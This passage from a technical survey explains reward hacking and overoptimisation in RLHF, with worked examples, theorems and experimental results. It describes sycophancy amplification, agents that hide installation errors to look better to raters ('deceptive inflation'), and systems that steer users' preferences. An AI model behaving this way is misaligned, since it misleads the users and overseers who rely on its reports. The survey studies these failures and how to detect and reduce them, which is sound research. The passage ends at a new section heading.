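The experiments involved no human designers; the researchers chose the proxies at random or fixed them in advance. The method also needs its candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

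Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took up that suggestion in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their system asks the designer to compare reward functions, and it chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about the true one. It did substantially better than the original method in new test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as evidence about a common objective.

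These methods are designed for mistakes about situations the designer overlooked. They offer less protection if the designer misjudges behaviour in training. If Alice rewards flattering answers because she believes they are accurate, the methods will infer that she probably wants flattery.

### How far a measured correlation can be trusted

Another approach is to measure how well the proxy works on familiar behaviour and limit how far optimisation can move from that behaviour. Almost no imperfect proxy is unhackable in the strict sense, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker standard, which requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

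They measure distance from the base policy with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more likely each outcome has become, minus one. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

To prove this, subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, with both on that standard scale. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

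Best-of-n sampling shows how much protection this provides. For continuous scores, its χ² divergence is (n−1)²/(2n−1), which follows from the same reasoning as the formula for KL divergence. The table assumes a single prompt, normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Answers drawn (n) | Gain in proxy | χ² divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if proxy and objective are jointly normal |
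|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | None | 2.26 |

The guarantee stops holding between 50 and 60 draws, although in the jointly normal case more draws would keep helping. With a correlation of 0.99, it holds for about a thousand draws. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible pattern of error with the given correlation.

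It also covers the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat a penalty on KL divergence. In the earlier example with a threshold of a million, the new policy gained 15 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence was about 100 million. χ² heavily penalises outputs that the base policy almost never produced, because it averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities rather than the logarithm of that ratio.

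For systems that act over many steps, the choice of which distance to limit also matters. If a program that controls an insulin pump gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, each action stays close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising changes in actions alone cannot guarantee against reward hacking. They therefore penalise changes in the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each situation. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

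The penalties were tested in five simulated environments. One was a traffic simulator in which the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block motorway entrances, which raised the average speed but left the cars behind them stuck. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs. Higher numbers are better, and each row uses a different scale.

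| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

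The χ² penalty beat the base policy every time, while unpenalised optimisation always did worse. The advantage over the usual KL penalty was large for insulin and small for the language model. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires a measure of the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, policies trained directly on the true reward did far better, at −2.65, so avoiding reward hacking still left most of the possible improvement unrealised.

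The guarantee has other limits. It does not cover anything the base policy never does, even if that would be an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation below one, there is an environment in which a better policy exists but the bound can never certify it. Finally, a sample of a few thousand outputs may miss rare, very large errors, which would make the measured correlation too high.

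Most importantly, the correlation has to be with the intended objective. In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers did not train a policy on it because they had found that a policy could hack it too under enough optimisation pressure. If a company checks its reward model against users' ratings, the bound applies only to the ratings. Suppose the reward model has a correlation of 0.9 with approval, and approval has a correlation of 0.9 with quality. The correlation between the reward model and quality could then be as low as 0.62, and the guarantee of better quality under best-of-n would no longer hold beyond eight draws. To measure the correlation with quality, the company needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on what users approve of, at least for a sample of the base policy's answers.

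## Formal models of error in human feedback

Some error in human judgement is random and averages out with more data. If judges pick the better of two answers 60% of the time and otherwise err at random, a majority of 100 judgements favours the worse answer about 2% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 practically never does. But if 60% of judges prefer the worse answer, more judgements make the wrong result more certain.

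Researchers have modelled several lasting errors in human feedback. Judges may prefer answers that agree with them to accurate ones. They may choose something for what it leads to, while the algorithm treats it as chosen for its own sake. They may see only part of what a system did. They may also disagree with each other, and the system may change what they want.

### Judges who prefer agreement

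Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes an assistant more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the base policy's answers by exp(s·r), where r is the reward and s = 1/β is the optimisation pressure. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after training is then

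average of A·exp(s·r) / average of exp(s·r),

where both averages are over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the original rate, which is the average of A, gives the change:

covariance of A and exp(s·r) / average of exp(s·r).

The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with exponentiated reward.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At a pressure of 1, the odds of agreeing rather than correcting rise by a factor of 2.72. The rate of agreement becomes 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or 54%.

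| Pressure (s) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that if a base policy almost never endorses a mistake, training has little of that behaviour to amplify. The last column suggests that this protects an assistant under moderate optimisation pressure but not under high pressure.

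Best-of-n has a similar effect, but it depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on the difference between their scores. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, the selected answer agrees unless all n draws are corrections. If each draw has a 30% chance of agreeing, the selected answer agrees 51% of the time with two draws, 76% with four and 97% with ten.

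Agreement can rise under optimisation even when corrections have a higher average reward than agreeing answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 4, so that agreeing answers average 0.4. A pressure of 0.25 lowers agreement from 30% to 28%, but a pressure of 1 raises it to 50%, because the few agreeing answers that score 4 become much more common.

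The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the judges' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices correctly, the average gap equals the average log-odds of judges choosing the agreeing answer. So even if most judges prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons, agreeing answers may not get a higher average reward. For example, if judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is excellent, the average log-odds are about −0.1, and corrections get a slightly higher average reward.

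The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate does not cancel it. Judges may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Their derivation already assumes unlimited comparisons, so more of the same data would not help, but judges less inclined to favour agreement would.

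To see how common the bias is, they took factual questions with known answers and added a false belief to each. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others disputes the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured the agreeing answers on roughly 30% to 40%.

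The researchers then applied best-of-n to a model without telling it to agree or disagree. On prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, the selected answers agreed more often as n grew, and on the other prompts they agreed less often. This result is partly due to the method, since best-of-n selects whatever the reward model scores highly. But the researchers had measured the reward gap on another model's answers, so the test also shows that the gap carries over between models. Across all prompts, the model endorsed more false beliefs after RLHF than before it. These results do not establish that the judges caused the bias, because errors in training a reward model can also make it favour agreement. However, when a 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term user feedback.

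Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

(1/s) × log( average of exp(s·r) for agreeing answers / average of exp(s·r) for corrections ),

or zero if this is negative. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is one point, which returns agreement to 30%. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the result is the closest in KL divergence to what RLHF would otherwise have produced. It does nothing about the original 30%.

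The penalty requires a detector for both a false belief and agreement with it, and this detector is itself a proxy. An assistant could learn to support a false belief by mentioning only the evidence in its favour, which the detector might not count as agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit such errors. They did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

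*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason feedback may fail to correct sycophancy. It models an assistant as an agent that learns how the world works from the responses to its own behaviour, but can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy. When people approve of its flattery, their approval confirms its belief that it was accurate. Depending on the rewards, the agent either settles into sycophancy or alternates between sycophantic and honest behaviour. The argument applies only if a trained assistant forms beliefs about its feedback, which RLHF does not require.

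### Choices that reflect what comes next

Even if judges prefer the right things, an algorithm can misinterpret their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who loves ice cream but orders vegetables for her health. An assistant that takes her order as a sign of enjoyment will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper shows that even a slight confusion of means and ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

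In this model, a system spends most of its time waiting, which is worth zero points. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching an intermediate stage, which is worth −1 point. From there it can stay indefinitely or go straight to the goal, which is worth, say, 1,000 points. After reaching the goal, it returns to waiting. The best policy is always to move on, which earns about 9.8 points per step on average.

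If people judge each situation by the total reward they expect from it, the intermediate stage looks almost as good to them as the goal, because the goal comes next.

| Situation | True reward | Total reward it promises, compared with waiting | Learned reward if 5% of it reflects what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate stage | −1 | 979 | 48 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |

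A system that maximises the learned reward stays at the intermediate stage forever. There it earns 48 points per step under the learned reward, compared with about 10 for repeatedly going on to the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, this happens once what comes next accounts for just over 1% of the learned reward.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove the error that arises when judges compare single steps by what they lead to but the algorithm assumes they are comparing immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward for a step then equals the total reward the judges expect from it, apart from a constant. When judges compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned reward is a mixture of immediate reward and this expected total. The error does not cancel out along every route, as some harmless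 changes to a reward function do, so the system can collect extra reward at every step.

A better model of how people choose could help. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes one that scores a stretch of behaviour by the rewards along the way plus the value of the final situation, and estimates both from people's choices. With this model, more data would help to separate means from ends. But the separation must be very accurate if a 1% error is enough to cause failure.

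Marklund and colleagues expect problems when a system can rarely return to the goal but can easily repeat a step on the way there. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no such step, so the problem mainly affects agents that act over time. They cite an agent trained on a learned reward to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from therapists' preferences to reward short periods without a compulsion. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the AI might keep asking for short periods and never build up to longer ones. Their theorem covers only the three-situation model, and they concede that a fixed mixture of means and ends is too simple to describe real learned rewards.

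### Judges who see only part of the work

People who rate an AI agent often see its report but not everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Under this assumption, ordinary RLHF learns a reward for how good the work looks to the raters.

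In one example from the literature, an agent installs software and leaves a log for the judge. The agent can suppress error messages, so a blank log may mean a hidden failure or no attempt at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and no attempt 0. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. A judge who thinks there is a 25% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure will value it at −2.

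| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1 | 2 |
| Does not install | 0 | −2 |

RLHF would therefore train the agent to hide its errors, which is the worst of the three. Normal logging looks best only if the judge thinks that more than 62.5% of blank logs hide a failure.

Suspicious judges cause a different problem. In another example, the software logs nothing when installation succeeds, so the judge assumes that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can prevent this by producing a long log, even though the judge would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

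"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that if no truly best policy looks as good to the judge as the best-looking policy, then the best-looking policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from a truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the gap widens. This means that the judge now overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or that the agent has sacrificed true value while making the judge underestimate less, which is overjustification, or both.

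More judgements of the same logs would not correct the error. Developers who knew exactly what judges believe could correct it, but only in some cases. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers can infer only an average of the values people place on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that error messages were off, the choices fit a value of 6 for both kinds of success, but they also fit 1 for a success with normal logging and 26 for a success with errors suppressed. The second pair would again teach the agent to suppress errors, and even unlimited data could not rule it out.

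In the example with the long log, by contrast, people's choices contain enough information to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations of the two examples. RLHF that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the data still left the values ambiguous.

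A different kind of data would help more. Developers could show judges the full record of some runs, or let them question the agent about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers are true. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic, because real judges are less rational than those in the model. Experiments have since found that people can be misled in this way.

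### Judges who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model's input does not identify who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that advises American high school students about college. Most of the assistant's users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, although some users badly need to know about it.

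Suppose that reading about the grant makes each of the richer 80% of students one point worse off and each of the other 20% twenty points better off. The average gain is 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores a response that mentions it about 1.4 points lower than one that doesn't. If the poorer students gained only two points each, the average would be a loss of 0.4 points, and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, however many there are.

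The earlier result, that noisy comparisons reveal how strongly someone prefers one option, applies to a single person whose choices vary. Here each person always chooses the same way, so the split shows only how many people are on each side, and the algorithm wrongly treats this split as strength of preference. If the disagreement affects every option in the same way, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit, apart from some unusual cases.

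When there are more than two options, reward learning ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other options. Suppose that 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B then ranks first with a Borda count of 70%, ahead of A with 60%, even though most judges prefer A to B.

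| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If the developers had left out C, A would have won. The learned objective therefore depends on which answers developers show people. The majority also has a reason to lie, because if its members claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

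Deciding by average benefit instead is not obviously right. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such a rule could be dangerous because it gives most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

One proposal is for a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement among judges. This was tested on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that predicted a range and scored each answer near the bottom of it did so on 13.4%, while its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, the same model scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of the prompts designed to elicit one.

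Caution would not have helped the students, though. If leaving out the grant is worth zero to everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is −1, so a cautious assistant would still leave it out. Recording each user's income would show that the two groups want different things, but the developers would still have to measure how much the grant matters to each group and decide how to weigh the two groups' interests.

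### When most judges share a bias

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) models each rating as the true reward plus the judge's bias plus random noise. Averaging many ratings removes the noise and works well when judges' errors are independent, but it does not remove a bias that most judges share.

Suppose an accurate answer has a true reward of 1 and a flattering answer has a true reward of 0. Three judges in ten rate them correctly, and the other seven reverse the ratings. The flattering answer then averages 0.7 and the accurate one 0.3, no matter how many ratings each judge provides. A system that learns efficiently from these ratings will soon choose flattery almost every time and lose one point of true reward with each flattering answer, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of answers. Giving more weight to judges who agree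 with the consensus makes the error worse, because the consensus is wrong.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose checking the judges instead. From time to time, the system compares their ratings with an independent test, such as a known fact or a safety rule, and multiplies each judge's weight by

exp( −η × |rating − test result| ),

where η sets how quickly it withdraws trust. If the seven biased judges are always off by one point, the other three are always right and η is 0.5, the biased judges' share of the total weight drops from 70% to under 2% after ten checks. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the method finds the best policy even when 80% of the judges are adversarial.

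A few independent checks can thus do what any amount of extra feedback from the same judges cannot, but only if the checks cover the questions on which the judges are biased. If the checks test arithmetic and the judges flatter people only about their business plans, the biased judges keep their weight. The proof assumes that the checks are unbiased and that truthful judges fit them better on average, by a fixed margin. A small enough bias can still go undetected amid the noise in the checks. The method can only shift weight between judges, so it can't correct an error that all of them share.

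### Judges whom the system changes

In the models so far, people's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that change over time, partly in response to what the system does. The same action can then be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones, and someone has to decide which preferences should count.

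Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He does not want to see them and would rate the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the objective is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and leaving him alone is worth zero, showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

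Counting only Bob's final preferences makes it even easier to justify influencing him. Once converted, he approves of having seen the first conspiracy theory, so converting him is rewarded within a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary RLHF for chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

A system that followed Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would try to convert him back if he changed his mind. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to become a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant persuades him to become one, and he comes to hate it. A system that followed his original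 ambition would keep pushing him to write.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Initial | Can lock people into old preferences or make them unhappy |
| Current, at every step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Those people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
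| Current, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Current, without planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
| Every set that the person could come to have | Allows only what is at least as good as inaction under all of them, which may be nothing |

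Shorter planning can prevent some harmful influence, since a system that looks only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob under his current preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse. Suppose a person can have only two sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. But shorter planning can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

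More data could show how people's preferences change, and a comparison with people who don't use the system could show how much of the change it caused, but neither would determine which preferences should count. If the example involved exercise that a reluctant man comes to enjoy instead of conspiracy theories, the ratings could be exactly the same, but many people would want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard suits every case, though they are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

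## Experiments with learned and programmed rewards

To test whether optimising a proxy lowers the true objective, researchers have to measure both throughout training, and paying people to judge that many answers is expensive. In place of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true objective. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, optimised language models against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

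### How the gold score rises and falls

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

d × (a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d × (a − b·log d).

The base policy's average score is set to zero. The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets the initial gain and b sets how soon overoptimisation cancels it.

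If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to its starting value at d = 5.

| Distance (d) | Divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these numbers, 24 million draws produce no more gain than six. Few developers would draw enough answers to lose the whole gain, but 1,400 draws are feasible. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b, which is about 2.7 times as far from the base policy. This formula can't be right very near the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

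Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the best fits, rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer normally sees.

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation, and b fell smoothly as their size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence.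 Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

They ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent normal noise can't explain why the gold score falls, because with such noise it would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as much longer ones. Heavy-tailed error is another possible cause.

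The experiment used a gold model in place of human judges, so it did not measure the gap between human approval and quality. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family of models and may have shared errors. If so, the experiment understated how far a proxy can diverge from human judgement. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

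### Training without a separate reward model

Leaving out the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. The developer puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to people's choices.

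In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these algorithms to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the divergence increased, quality rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models typically peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

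The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments. This may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier result on policy size.

Penalising length did not prevent the decline, so the models must also have been exploiting other features. The decline could not have been predicted from the training figures either. Among models of the same size, those that were better at predicting which answer people had chosen did not write better summaries.

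### Several reward models and fresh comparisons

If a proxy's errors cause the decline, averaging several proxies might help, but only with errors that they don't share. Suppose each proxy's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of k proxies then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With a correlation of 0.5, five proxies reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of them can reduce it below 0.5.

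*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested groups of reward models, called ensembles, with a gold model in place of people. One cautious way to combine the members' scores is to use the lowest. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious methods substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels contained random errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models beat single models, and worked best when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text). Members that differed only in their final training on human comparisons shared more errors. Some faults survived in every ensemble because all members made the same mistakes. Members probably also share any mistakes that come from the human judges, since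 they all learn from the same choices.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that, if a and b stay the same, splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. A second round would add 0.69·b·d, a third another 0.41·b·d, and a fourth another 0.29·b·d.

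In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, roughly as predicted, and every version of the method left a little overoptimisation.

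Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons still did much better than the first reward model, although it had no more data. This suggests that performance depends on which answers the comparisons cover, as well as on the number of comparisons. Restarting each round from the base policy was safest, because a badly overoptimised policy rarely recovered.

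All four rounds used the same gold model, whose preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment does not cover mistakes by the judges.

### AI judges with written rubrics

Some developers replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that grades answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. A medical rubric might award points for naming the likely diagnosis and for explaining when to seek urgent care. The grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

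Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. On a sample of answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 76% to 83% of the criteria, and the strong judge on 92%. The panel also graded the trained model's answers during training, but its grades did not affect the reward. The table covers criteria that the judge credited at one check but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier, and shows how many of them all three panel members rejected.

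| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

As training with the weak judge continued, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times, but it made the same kinds of error. Both judges gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, for points that the answer only implied, and for statements that were merely on the right topic.

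Using a stronger judge did not make the rubric a better measure of quality. When the panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

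About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The result resembles the theorems on omitted attributes, since the model lost little reward by padding answers with doubtful claims. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on differently balanced rubrics, so they can't be sure the imbalance caused the decline.

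They also propose a warning sign that requires no panel and can reveal a bad judge, though not a bad rubric. They let the policy see the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would have been to give those answers without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, near the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score was still rising. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

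These comparisons depend on a panel of AI models, which may share blind spots with the judges they check. The panel's verdicts did match those of human experts about as well as experts match each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it couldn't make one judge's score fall while another's rises. But a bias against long answers could, because the trained model's answers grew longer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

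*Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly omitting some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its outputs to any particular list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, but neither method grounds the rubric in facts.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) derived a judging rubric from known outcomes. They used simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can check the final database to see whether an agent did what the customer asked. A language model repeatedly revised the rubric to bring the judge's verdicts closer to these outcomes. On new tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts with this rubric and 17.3% with a generic one, a difference of three attempts. Nobody trained an agent against the new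 rubric, so it is unclear whether the advantage would survive optimisation.

### Rewards calculated by a program

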